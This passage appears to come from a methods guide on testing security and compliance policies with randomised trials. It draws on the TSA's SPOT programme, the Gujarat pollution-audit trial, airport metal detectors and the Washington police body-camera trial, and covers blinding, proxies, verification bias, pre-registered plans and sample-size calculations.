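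The officers' searches will find contraband on 1.4% of the passengers they search (60% of 2%, plus 40% of 0.5%), compared with 0.65% for random searches. Behaviour detection will look more than twice as effective as random searching, even though the officers could have done equally well by ignoring behaviour and searching the same mix of young men and other passengers. A comparison group with that mix would show this, because its yield would also be 1.4%.

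This appears to have happened in the small 2010 study of another country's programme. The advantage of behaviour-based selection over random selection disappeared once the researchers matched the two groups on physical attributes. GAO's public report does not name the study or the country. The researchers counted only referrals for further questioning, not what passengers were carrying.

The study is good evidence that appearance explained the original advantage over random selection, but weak evidence that behaviour is useless. If the officials who decided on further questioning also went by appearance, they would have questioned both matched groups equally often, even if the behaviour contained useful information. A small sample can also miss a real difference.

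Researchers can also match the groups on too many attributes. SPOT's list of signs included aspects of a passenger's appearance as well as behaviour. If a heavy coat in July is one of the signs, matching the groups on clothing removes part of what the policy claims to detect. Researchers should match only on attributes that officers are not supposed to use, such as ethnicity.

Building a matched group at the checkpoint would mean choosing people to search because of their ethnicity. DHS policy forbids staff to consider race or ethnicity in daily screening in all but the most exceptional cases. A better method is to search a large random sample, record the age, sex and ethnicity of everyone searched, and then compare suspicious passengers with randomly selected ones who match them. This way, officers don't select anyone by appearance, but the airport has to record sensitive data about the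 people it searches.

### What to randomise

After choosing the comparator, researchers have to decide what to assign to the policy or control group. They could assign individual passengers, officers, shifts, checkpoints or whole airports.

| Unit | Example | How one group can affect the other |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Extra questions for randomly chosen passengers | Officers carry habits over from one passenger to the next |
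| Officer | New training for half of the officers | Trained officers teach their colleagues |
| Shift | A new search procedure on randomly chosen mornings | Frequent travellers hear about it and remain wary on other days |
| Checkpoint | A new scanner at some checkpoints | People with something to hide go to another checkpoint |
| Site | A publicly announced measure at some airports | Offenders move to another airport |

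Randomising many small units makes the two groups very similar, and a busy airport can randomise thousands of passengers in a day. If a trial randomises only ten airports, chance alone might put the three busiest in the same group. Passengers at one airport also tend to resemble one another, so a trial that randomises airports needs many more passengers in total.

A trial that randomly assigns officers to training should also randomly assign where they work. If a supervisor sent the trained officers to the international terminal, any difference in results could be due to the terminal rather than the training.

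The main reason to randomise larger units, despite their disadvantages, is spillover, which occurs when a policy affects people or places in the control group. For example, an airport might train 20 of its 40 officers to spot forged passports. If those 20 teach the others what they learned and all 40 improve equally, the trial will show no difference between the groups, and the training will appear to have failed even though it helped everyone. Randomising whole airports would prevent this, since officers at different airports rarely meet.

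Deterrence usually requires large units too, because it depends on what people believe. A smuggler who hears that an airport has introduced random searches doesn't know which lane or hour the computer has chosen. If he stays at home, he is absent from the control lanes as well as the treated ones. A trial that randomises lanes can therefore measure detection, but it will miss most of the deterrence.

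### When offenders move instead of stopping

Even whole airports may be too small a unit if offenders can easily switch between them, which security researchers call displacement. The policy then reduces crime where it applies and increases it elsewhere, so a simple comparison counts the displaced crime twice.

Suppose 20 airports each have 100 smuggling attempts a year, and ten of them introduce a new measure. The measure shifts 20 attempts from each treated airport to a different untreated one but prevents none. Treated airports now have 80 attempts each and the others 120. Comparing the two groups will make it look as if the measure cut smuggling attempts by a third, although the total is still 2,000.

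Researchers can look for effects on untreated airports by randomising in two stages. They first randomly assign some regions to have the measure at most of their airports and others to have it at few or none, then randomly select the airports within each region. If smuggling rises at untreated airports in regions where most others have the measure, offenders are probably moving to them. If it falls there, the measure may be deterring people across the region. The method is expensive, and it can't detect movement to targets that nobody is monitoring, such as a railway station or another country.

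### A phased rollout in random order

Agencies rarely introduce a measure everywhere at once because they have to hire and train staff first, as the TSA did in the years when SPOT grew from 42 airports to 176. Airports still waiting for the measure can serve as controls if a computer randomizes the order. Researchers often call this a stepped-wedge trial.

Suppose an agency plans to introduce a measure at 24 airports, six at a time, and collects the same outcome data at all 24 from the beginning.

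| Quarter | Airports with the measure | Airports still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 18 | 6 |
| 5 | 24 | 0 |

Every airport gets the measure within a year, so none goes without it permanently. In quarters 2 to 4, the researchers can compare airports that have the measure with airports that don't, as long as they compare them within the same quarter. Simply pooling all the quarters would confuse the effect of the measure with the effect of the time of year, as in the SPOT study, because most of the data without the measure come from early quarters.

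The agency also has to stick to the order set by the draw. If officials move a worrying airport to the front, the early group becomes riskier than the late group. If officers at waiting airports start using the new methods after hearing about them from colleagues, the difference between the groups will look too small. If an emergency forces officials to move an airport forward, the researchers can still analyse it according to its original place in the draw, but the comparison will be less clear.

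A rollout can't show the long-run effect very well, because by quarter 5 no airports are left to serve as controls, and officers at the last six have only just begun. An agency that expects its staff to improve with practice should leave longer gaps between the steps.

### Separating selection from search

Choosing two comparable groups is only half the work, because staff can still treat them differently afterwards, as probably happened in the SPOT study. A better version of that trial would go like this:

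1. A selection team watches the queue and picks out passengers according to the policy. For each one, a computer picks a random passenger from the same checkpoint and hour. The random draw covers everyone in the queue, including people the team finds suspicious. Leaving these people out would make the random group artificially harmless.
2. Each selected passenger gets a card with a number and goes to a separate search area. The reason for the selection stays in a locked file. If both methods pick the same person, officers search that person once and the researchers count the result in both groups.
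3. A search team that has not seen the queue carries out the same checks on everybody, in the same order. It treats travelling companions in the same way for both groups.
4. One escalation rule applies to both groups, such as the one the SPOT auditors suggested. If outstanding warrants count as an outcome, the police have to run a warrant check on every passenger in both groups.
5. The searchers write down what they found and then guess which group the passenger belonged to. The researchers open the locked file only after the records are complete.

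The searchers' guesses about which group each passenger came from show whether the blinding worked. If half of the passengers come from each group and the searchers guess right about half of the time, they probably couldn't tell the groups apart. If they guess right 80% of the time, a difference in finds between the groups may again reflect how carefully they searched.

Perfect blinding may be impossible because a passenger who sweated and fidgeted in the queue will probably still be sweating at the search table. Sending bags and documents to a separate room without their owners, as in the trial of the two questions, reduces this problem. Pat-downs can't be blinded this way, so the researchers should report the bag searches separately and trust them more.

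The comparison doesn't require officers to let a suspicious person go. The selection team can call the police at any time if it sees an immediate danger, as long as the researchers record the case and have decided in advance how to count it.

### A randomised trial of pollution audits

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of this kind on a different safeguard policy. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that might pollute heavily have to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who therefore has a reason to report low figures. The researchers worked with the regulator to test a reform of this system over two years.

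The researchers randomly assigned half of 633 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to the reform and left the rest under the existing system. They then collected more detailed information and removed factories that turned out not to be subject to the audit rule, which left 233 in the reform group and 240 in the control group. They applied the same criteria to both groups, which matters because exclusions after randomisation can ruin a trial.

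The reform had four parts:

- Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had chosen at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. It was 45,000 rupees in the first year, while factories in the control group reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this might happen but not where or when.
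- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were close to those of the colleges. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To find out whether auditors were lying, the researchers needed independent measurements in both groups. Towards the end of the second year, they had the same colleges make unannounced visits to factories in the control group, using the same procedures. The auditors of those factories didn't know that anyone might check their work. If they had known, they might have become more honest, and the control group would no longer have represented the existing system.

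Under the existing system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The reform cut the rate of false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In a survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reform group, and the dirtiest factories had improved the most.

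Random assignment rules out many other explanations, but the audit data still had limitations. Around 30% of factories submitted no audit in a given year, so the results on honesty apply only to those that did. Submission rates were similar in the first year, at 70% in the reform group and 74% in the control group. The researchers also chose which control factories to recheck partly to cover auditors who worked in both groups, so these factories were not a random sample. The pollution survey is less affected by these problems because it set out to cover every factory and reached 89% of the reform group and 84% of the control group.

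Nine audit firms worked in both groups in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more truthfully when they worked under the reform, so the result can't be due only to better auditors joining it. But the reform may also have spilled over into these firms' work in the control group. If it made them more careful there too, its true effect was larger than the trial's estimate.

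The trial can't show which of the four parts mattered, because every factory in the reform group got all of them. The higher fee might have been unnecessary, or the random checks alone might have produced the whole effect. This matters to a government with little money, because the new fee was nearly twice the old price. The researchers found some signs that the accuracy bonus had its own effect, but the bonus began for everyone at the same time, so there was no randomized comparison to test it.

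The researchers could have assigned each of the four parts by a separate draw, producing 16 combinations. Their reason for expecting the parts to work best together is fairly convincing. A higher fee does little if nobody checks the auditor, since a factory can still pay for a good report. Even with checks, little changes if auditors still win customers by being known as lenient. Testing the parts one by one might therefore have produced four disappointing results. It seems sensible to test the package first and remove parts in later trials if it works.

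### Metal detectors and interrupted time series

Sometimes a government introduces a measure everywhere on the same day and leaves no control group. US airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. Researchers can then compare the period after the change with what the earlier trend would have led them to expect. This method is called an interrupted time series, and a simple version looks like this:

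attacks in period t = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T)

Here T is the period in which the policy starts, and D is 0 before T and 1 from T on. The first two terms describe the earlier trend, c is the sudden jump or drop when the policy starts, and d is any change in the trend afterwards. If a policy works at once and then wears off, c will be negative and d positive.

*Assessing the impact of terrorist-thwarting policies* (Enders, Cauley and Sandler, 1990) applied interrupted time series to four measures: metal detectors, better security for US embassies, tougher American laws on terrorism, and the US air strike on Libya in April 1986. Metal detectors were the most successful. This agrees with the economist William Landes, who found in 1978 that hijackings had become far rarer after the detectors arrived, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing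 Terrorism*.

The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler suspected that counting only hijackings was misleading. They assumed that terrorist groups economise on their resources as businesses do, and switch to another kind of attack when one becomes harder to carry out. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) tested this on quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. It used vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each kind from the recent numbers of every kind, with added terms for the policies. This method can therefore estimate, for example, how kidnappings change after a policy aimed at hijackings.

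Researchers found that metal detectors had reduced hijackings but that some other kinds of attack had increased. Better protection for embassies also seems to have led terrorists to attack people instead of buildings, according to Sandler in an article by the US research funder NSF. This may have resulted in fewer recorded incidents but more casualties. A researcher who counted only attacks on embassies, or even all attacks, could have mistaken this for success.

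The biggest danger in a study without a control group is that something else changed at about the same time as the policy. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba, a favourite destination of hijackers, agreed to prosecute or return them. Quarterly data can hardly separate the effect of that agreement from the effect of the metal detectors introduced in January. Governments also tend to act after an unusually bad period, as the US did after a wave of hijackings, and attacks might then have become rarer even without the policy.

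The data are also limited. The 21 years contain 84 quarters, and only 20 of them came before the metal detectors. The researchers had to use these data to estimate the earlier trends, the links between different kinds of attack and the effects of six policies.

The fall in hijackings is still fairly convincing evidence that the policy had an effect. It came soon after the policy, and the mechanism is obvious, because guns are much harder to take through a metal detector. The rise in other attacks is less clearly due to the policy. Terrorist groups came and went during the 1970s for many reasons, and those changes could also have altered the mix of attacks. A country that had not yet installed metal detectors could serve as a comparison, but if hijackers moved there, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit.

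### Seven usable studies

Evidence on counter-terrorism measures is scarce even if one accepts designs like these. In 2006 the criminologists Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley published a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, a research network that reviews evidence on social policy. They searched for every study that described a programme or outcome as related to terrorism. According to the Chicago Policy Review's *The Billion Dollar Question* (2016), they found over 20,000 documents, of which seven met the minimum standard for an evaluation.

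Seven studies is very few for the whole field, even allowing for the fact that most writing about terrorism never set out to evaluate a policy. The seven contained 86 findings, about 12 per study, on measures that ranged from metal detectors and embassy security to harsher punishments, UN resolutions and military retaliation. Because so many findings come from the same few studies, they are far less informative than 86 independent studies would be.

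According to a summary by the government department Public Safety Canada, the available studies did not show consistently positive effects, and some measures might even have increased terrorism. Metal detectors appeared to reduce hijackings but may have led to more attacks of other kinds, such as assassinations.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that evaluates crime prevention methods, rates airport metal detectors and passenger screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. This is reasonable given the evidence, but a reader could easily mistake the rating for a claim about terrorism as a whole.

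### Is it ethical to withhold security?

Many officials would say there is a good reason for the shortage of trials. A doctor who gives a new drug to half of her patients can monitor the rest closely, but an airport that leaves half of its passengers unprotected might learn of its mistake only when a plane explodes, and the victims will never have agreed to take part.

This objection is strong for some trials. It would be indefensible to switch off metal detectors at randomly chosen airports, because there is good reason to believe they prevent hijackings. It would also be indefensible to withhold a measure from an airport that has received a specific threat.

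However, most of the designs above don't take away anything that people already have. The control group in Gujarat kept the existing audits. In a comparison with random selection, officers still search everyone they find suspicious and add random searches. The burden falls on the randomly chosen passengers, who lose about 13 minutes and some privacy. In a phased rollout, some airports wait, but they would have to wait anyway while the agency hires staff. A random order is then no less fair than most alternatives, unless officials already know which airports are in the greatest danger. If they do, they can start with those airports and randomise the order of the rest.

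The objection also assumes that the measure works. If it doesn't, the control group loses nothing and may be better off. An ineffective screen can make staff careless about other precautions, as the National Research Council feared with the polygraph, and it uses money that might have paid for something better. Lum (2008) argued that governments should also scientifically evaluate their existing policies. This is harder than testing a new measure because it may involve withdrawing one already in place, but an agency can often begin by varying how much of the measure each place gets.

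Medical trials often have an independent committee that can stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse. Such a committee would be less useful in a screening trial, because attacks are so rare that it would probably see none in either group. It could instead track more frequent events, such as weapons found in later searches, and stop the trial if the control airports miss far more of them.

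Publicity creates a harder problem, because attackers can also read a published list of the airports without a new measure. The agency can keep the list secret until the trial is over, or announce only that some airports are using the measure. But smugglers and terrorists will then be equally wary of every airport, so the trial can't show whether the measure deters them. To find that out, the agency has to let them learn which airports use it, which is easier to justify for cigarette smuggling than for bombs.

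## What should be measured, and what must be fixed before the trial starts?

Attacks are usually too rare to compare between a trial's two groups, so researchers count a proxy, a more common event that stands in for the threat. One proxy should be the primary outcome, the single measure used to judge whether the policy works.

### Would an attacker score on it?

A simple way to test a proxy is to ask whether the event it counts would happen to a competent attacker at the checkpoint, and who else it would happen to.

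| Proxy | Would an attacker score? | Who else scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Only if he is wanted, or the search finds his weapon | Drunk passengers, people with old warrants |
| Contraband | Yes, if he carries something and the search finds it | People with cannabis or a forgotten pistol |
| Referral for a closer check | Only if officers find him suspicious, which is what the trial should test | Nervous flyers |
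| Complaint | No | Innocent people who disliked the search |

Referrals are the worst choice for a primary outcome, because a policy that flags more people always produces more of them. Complaints give some indication of the burden on the public but no information about attackers.

The SPOT study did badly on this test. DHS's *SPOT Referral Report Appendices A through E* (2011) defined high-risk travellers as people "knowingly and intentionally attempting to defeat the airport security process". A drunk passenger doesn't fit that definition, but his arrest counted as a success. A sober bomber with a genuine passport and no criminal record would have counted only if officers found the bomb. According to GAO, the TSA's database listed six reasons for arrest: forged documents, illegal immigration, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and "other", which would have included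 a bomb.

A poor proxy can also change what officers look for. The Intercept (2015) reported that drug smugglers and undocumented immigrants often look nervous or carry false papers, and quoted an anonymous former behaviour detection officer who said this was why officers "started rounding up all the Mexicans". One officer's account is weak evidence about a national programme, but the incentive is clear, because looking for undocumented immigrants leads to arrests while looking for a bomber will almost certainly lead to none.

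Contraband is the best of the four proxies for a checkpoint, but it needs narrowing because someone who forgot a pocket knife has no reason to behave like someone hiding one. The researchers could count only weapons and similar items that a passenger seems to have hidden deliberately, as judged by a panel that doesn't know which group the passenger was in. This leaves fewer cases, so the trial has to be larger. Adding cannabis back in to get more cases would be a mistake, because the trial would then mostly measure how well officers find cannabis.

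### Misses, false alarms, delay and cost

A policy can find more weapons just by searching more people. The trial therefore also has to measure the weapons the policy misses and its costs, even though the policy is judged on one outcome.

SPOT seems to have used a lot of time and money for each arrest. The 61,000 referrals in 2011 and 2012 lasted about 13 minutes each, which took roughly 13,000 hours of passengers' time, or 36 hours per arrest. The whole programme cost $398 million in those two years. If only half of that went to the 49 airports where officers made these referrals, each arrest cost more than $500,000. An agency should know the cost per arrest before it expands a programme, although this figure leaves out any deterrence and would be a bargain if the arrests had stopped bombings.

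GAO recommended in 2010 that the TSA adopt more outcome-oriented measures, and in November 2012 the TSA completed a plan listing 40 that it needed. By June 2013 it had collected some information on 18 of them. The gaps included the base rate, agreement between officers, and the share of passengers whom officers properly assessed. Two TSA analyses had assumed that an officer could assess 450 passengers an hour, or one every eight seconds, but the agency had no data to check this.

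Misses are the hardest item to measure, because officers have to search some of the people whom the policy lets through.

### How unequal checks create a false difference

Suppose a trial of a worthless policy has a policy group and a control group, each with 10,000 passengers, 200 of whom are carrying contraband. Officers search the policy group thoroughly and find 80% of the contraband, but they search the control group quickly and find 40%.

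| | Policy group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers carrying contraband | 200 | 200 |
| Share found by the search | 80% | 40% |
| Passengers caught | 160 | 80 |

The policy appears to double the yield. More data won't correct this error, since a trial ten times as large would produce 1,600 against 800 and make the wrong result look more certain.

The remedy is to give everyone the same check. If a thorough search of 20,000 people is too expensive, the researchers can randomly choose 2,000 from each group, have one team search them all thoroughly, and compare only those 4,000. If each sample contains 40 carriers and the search misses a fifth of them, the team would find about 32 in each group, and the false difference would disappear.

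Unequal checks also distort the hit rate of a single policy. Suppose 100 of 10,000 passengers carry contraband, and officers flag 500 people, including 40 of the carriers. The true hit rate is 40%. But if officers search only the people they flagged, the only carriers they find are ones they flagged, so the hit rate appears to be 100%.

Searching a random tenth of the 9,500 unflagged passengers would find about 6 of the 60 missed carriers, assuming a perfect search. Simply adding these 6 to the 40 carriers found among flagged passengers gives a hit rate of 87% (40 out of 46), which is still far too high. Each of the 6 represents ten unflagged carriers, so the researchers should count them as 60, which gives the correct rate of 40% (40 out of 100).

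Medical researchers call this verification bias. It is common in their field because doctors usually send a patient for an invasive test only after a simpler one comes back positive. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only the positives inflates the hit rate, and that it also inflates the false alarm rate because the study leaves out most of the harmless people who passed.

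Reweighting works poorly when the sample contains only a few misses. If the airport's sample had happened to include 3 missed carriers instead of 6, the estimated hit rate would have been 57%, and with 9 it would have been 31%. Cronin and Vickers (2008) varied the number of misses in one simulated data set from 0 to 4 (*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*). The corrected accuracy index, the same measure as in the polygraph example, ranged from 0.550, barely better than a coin toss, to 0.852. A security screen will usually have few known misses, so an airport should search a large sample of unflagged passengers or report that it doesn't know the hit rate.

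### Do two officers see the same thing?

If officers disagree about whether the same passenger is suspicious, the result of a trial depends on who was on duty. GAO found that SPOT referral rates were related to how long an officer had been in the job, but those officers were watching different passengers. Measuring agreement requires officers to judge the same passengers.

An agency could test whether officers agree independently by filming a queue and having each officer score the same clips alone. Pairs of SPOT officers had to agree on a referral, but this was not such a test because they worked together. Suppose two officers watch film of the same 1,000 passengers and each flags 50, with 20 passengers flagged by both.

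| | Officer B flags | Officer B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Officer A flags | 20 | 30 |
| Officer A passes | 30 | 920 |

They agree on 940 passengers out of 1,000, which sounds excellent. But two officers who each flagged 50 people at random would agree on about 905, because nearly everyone passes. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

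If two officers each flag 5% of passengers and make the same decision on 94% of passengers, their agreement is only slightly above the 90.5% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is then (0.940 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When one officer flags a passenger, there is only a 40% chance that the other does too.

Officers who contradict each other can't all be accurate, so low agreement would be more informative than high agreement, which could reflect a mistaken belief about liars that they all share. Agreement also needs to be measured among the members of the panel that decides whether a passenger hid an item deliberately.

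### What the plan has to fix

Pre-specifying a trial requires a complete written plan. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) is the current guideline for the protocols of randomised trials in medicine. Its companion, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, notes that protocols often leave out key elements. The airport that wants to ask passengers two questions before the X-ray might include the following in its plan.

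| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The questions lead officers to more prohibited items than standard screening does |
| Primary outcome | Items found per 1,000 passengers, from a fixed list |
| Smallest effect worth having | 1 extra item per 1,000 passengers |
| Sample size | Enough lane-hours to detect that effect |
| Exclusions | Nail scissors, and hours when the checkpoint was evacuated |
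| Stopping rule | Twelve weeks, with no early stop for good results |
| Analysis | Compare hours by the computer's draw, even where officers ignored it |
| Result that ends the policy | The 95% confidence interval lies entirely below 1 extra item |

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many trials, 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect. If the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.7 extra items per 1,000 passengers, the questions probably help, since the range excludes zero, but not enough to be worth the delay. If the plan didn't specify a smallest useful effect, the airport would announce this result as a statistically significant success.

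The interval might also run from 0.4 to 1.6, which would be inconclusive. The plan should specify what happens then, for example that the trial continues for another twelve weeks or that the questions stop. DHS and GAO argued about this only after the SPOT results were in, when 3,000 jobs depended on the outcome.

The stopping rule matters because results fluctuate during a trial. If a manager tests an ineffective policy five times at evenly spaced points, using the 5% significance level each time, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false success rises from 5% to about 14%. Researchers can check results early if they require stronger evidence at each check, but they have to fix those thresholds in advance.

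### 41 signs and four outcomes

Testing many outcomes increases the chance of a false positive, just as looking at the data many times does. The SPOT contractor tested 41 signs against 4 outcomes, for a total of 164 tests. If no sign were related to any outcome, about 8 of these tests (164 × 0.05) would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. Overlap between the outcomes doesn't change this average, but it makes chance findings cluster, because a sign that happens to correlate with forged documents will tend to correlate with contraband too.

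Chance alone does not explain the study's findings well. About half of the chance findings would be positive, so chance would be expected to produce about 4 positive links in total, but the contractor reported 14 signs with at least one positive link. Some of the 14 may still have been flukes, and no correction can fix the separate problem of unreliable records.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 164 tests would have to meet a threshold of about 0.03%. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but it will also miss many real links.

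The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among those that researchers report. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Researchers rank the p-values from all m tests from smallest to largest, then find the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k / m. They accept that result and every result before it in the ranking.

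Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.025, 0.041 and 0.30. Four are below 0.05. With the Bonferroni limit of 0.01, only one is significant. With the Benjamini-Hochberg limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, three are significant.

Splitting the data in half, as the SPOT contractor did, can be a strict test. If researchers accept a link only when it is significant in the same direction in both halves, a sign unrelated to the outcome will pass only about one time in 800. Still, none of these methods is as good as naming one primary outcome and treating any other findings as leads to test in a later trial.

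### Police body cameras in Washington, DC

*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) reported a trial that followed most of this advice. Supporters of body cameras expected police and the public to behave better on film. A well-known 2012 experiment in Rialto had suggested that cameras had a calming effect, according to Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*.

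Researchers in the Washington trial randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 of 2,224 officers. In most districts, they first paired officers with similar backgrounds and then gave a camera to one officer in each pair. The primary outcomes were recorded uses of force and civilian complaints. Officers largely kept to their assignments. Those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, and the others uploaded about 14.

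The plan, reprinted in the trial's *Supplementary Materials* (2019), specified the exact equation for the analysis, the units to leave out, and the dates for collecting data. It applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure within each family of outcomes and ruled out comparisons between types of officer unless a reviewer insisted on them. It also set default rules for decisions it did not cover. The researchers put the plan online before they had the full results, but they had already seen some results. An appendix contained those from two pilot districts, which supplied about a quarter of the officers in the main analysis.

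Cameras had no statistically significant effect on any outcome. Officers without cameras recorded about 807 uses of force per 1,000 officers per year, and those with cameras recorded about 74 more. The same researchers' earlier working paper, *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (2017), gives a confidence interval for this difference of about 95 fewer to 250 more. Complaints were also higher with cameras, by 57 per 1,000 officers on a base of 280.

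People can usually dismiss a null result by saying that the study was too small or that the researchers measured the wrong things. This trial was large enough to answer much of the first complaint. The data are hard to reconcile with a fall in recorded force of more than about 12%, though a fall of 10% remains possible, so the trial is better evidence against a dramatic effect than against any effect. The researchers answered the second complaint by naming these outcomes in their plan as the ones that cameras should change. This also stopped anyone from searching dozens of measures for a success and presenting it as the finding. When Yokum and colleagues later looked at force used at night, they said that this analysis was not in the plan.

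The proxies were still imperfect. Officers report their own uses of force, and being on film gives them more reason to report honestly, so verification was unequal. If officers without cameras reported 80% of incidents and those with cameras reported 90%, a real 11% fall in the use of force would look like no change. The researchers had warned in the plan that they couldn't separate changes in behaviour from changes in reporting. They thought a large hidden effect was implausible, which seems right, because hiding it would require a very large change in reporting.

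Complaints have a similar weakness. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020) reviewed the wider research in *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*. They found that cameras can reduce complaints, but it was unclear whether this was because encounters had improved or because people had become less willing to complain.

The researchers also warned in their plan that a null result might mean that everyone already behaved as if they were being filmed, because of mobile phones and colleagues' cameras. Officers with and without cameras attended about a third of calls together. The researchers found no general change in either group when the cameras were introduced, which makes spillover less likely but doesn't rule it out.

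The researchers could not specify in advance a result that would end the policy, because the law required every officer to have a camera by the end of 2016.

### Fixing a plan that nobody may read

The Washington team could publish its plan because nothing in it would help a violent officer. A plan for an airport trial might reveal which signs screening officers look for or which checkpoints have the new scanner. The need for secrecy justifies withholding such details, but not leaving them undecided until the results come in.

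The agency can lodge a sealed plan with an independent body, such as an audit office or inspector general, which records the date and later compares the plan with the final report. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing a single comma produces a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. The agency should add a long random number to the file before calculating the hash, so that an outsider who guesses the wording cannot confirm the guess.

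A hash proves only that a document existed by a certain date. A dishonest agency could write ten plans with different primary outcomes, publish their hashes in different places, and later reveal only the plan that made the policy look good. The independent body can prevent this by accepting only one plan per trial, giving it a public number, and dating every amendment. It should also keep the results away from the agency's analysts until the plan is final.

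A sealed plan can still be bad, so people with security clearance and no stake in the programme have to read all of it before the trial starts, including the list of signs and the rules for calling the police. The SPOT advisers did not have the list of signs and met too late to change the design.

Much of the plan can usually be public. An airport reveals little sensitive information by announcing that it will compare two procedures over twelve weeks, count the hidden weapons each one finds, and drop the new procedure unless it finds a stated percentage more than the other. It can keep the sites, the signs screeners look for, and the actual detection rates secret. The independent body can then announce whether the new procedure met the target without revealing how many weapons got through.

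## How many cases does a trial need?

An airport that has written down the smallest effect worth having can calculate how many passengers its trial needs. The calculation depends on statistical power, the probability that a trial finds a statistically significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. A trial with 80% power misses such a difference one time in five.

### The formula for two proportions

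Suppose officers find prohibited items on a share p₁ of passengers under the old procedure and p₂ under the new one. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give this formula for the number of cases in each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the power. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, which looks for a difference in either direction, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84.

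The formula compares the effect with chance fluctuations. The standard error measures how far the observed difference typically strays from the true one. It is calculated by dividing the term in square brackets by n and taking the square root. A result is significant if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that, or 2.80 from zero. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

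| What the trial counts | Old procedure | New procedure | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items found on ordinary passengers | 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| Items found on ordinary passengers | 0.1% | 0.15% | 78,400 |
| Planted test weapons caught | 60% | 80% | 79 |
| Planted test weapons caught | 60% | 70% | 354 |

The first trial needs about 300 times as many cases as the third because nearly all ordinary passengers carry nothing. With 23,500 passengers in each group, officers would find items on about 24 under the old procedure and 47 under the new one, so the comparison would be based on about 71 finds. In a trial with planted test cases, every case tests whether officers catch a weapon. The airport can use the smaller trial to answer its question only if planted cases are a good substitute for real ones.

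Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, point out that halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it. Their slightly different formula gives 82 instead of 79 for the third trial, a trivial difference compared with the uncertainty about p₁ and p₂.

The 5% significance level and 80% power are conventions. According to Naqvi and colleagues, the psychologist Jacob Cohen justified them on the grounds that a false positive is about four times as serious as a missed effect. That ratio is hard to defend for a cheap measure against a deadly threat, where missing a real benefit could be the worse mistake. Raising the power to 90% increases the first trial to about 31,500 passengers per group.

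Running a smaller trial in the hope of a large effect is a poor way to save money. With 5,000 passengers per group, the first trial would have only about 25% power. If it did find a significant benefit, it would tend to overestimate it, because the observed difference would usually have to be at least about 1.5 per 1,000 to be significant, when the true difference is 1 per 1,000.

Officers who ignore the computer's draw also reduce the trial's power. In a heart surgery trial that Hickey and colleagues describe, 16.4% of patients assigned to one operation and 3.9% of those assigned to the other did not receive their assigned operation. If officers used the wrong procedure at the same rates, the measured difference between the groups would shrink to about 80% of its true size, and the airport would need 57% more passengers to keep the same power.

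Assuming independent cases, the SPOT study had nearly 90% power to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, so its main problem was the unequal searches rather than its size.

### Why 20 tests of one officer are not 20 independent tests

The formula assumes that each case is independent of the others. Researchers who send 20 planted weapons past one officer learn a lot about that officer but much less about her colleagues. If she is unusually good, all 20 weapons will have a better than average chance of being caught.

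Statisticians call such a group of related cases a cluster. The intra-cluster correlation (ICC) measures how alike the results within a cluster are. It is 0 if two tests of the same officer are no more alike than tests of two different officers, and 1 if all tests of the same officer have the same result. When a trial assigns whole clusters to one group or the other, researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect:

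design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

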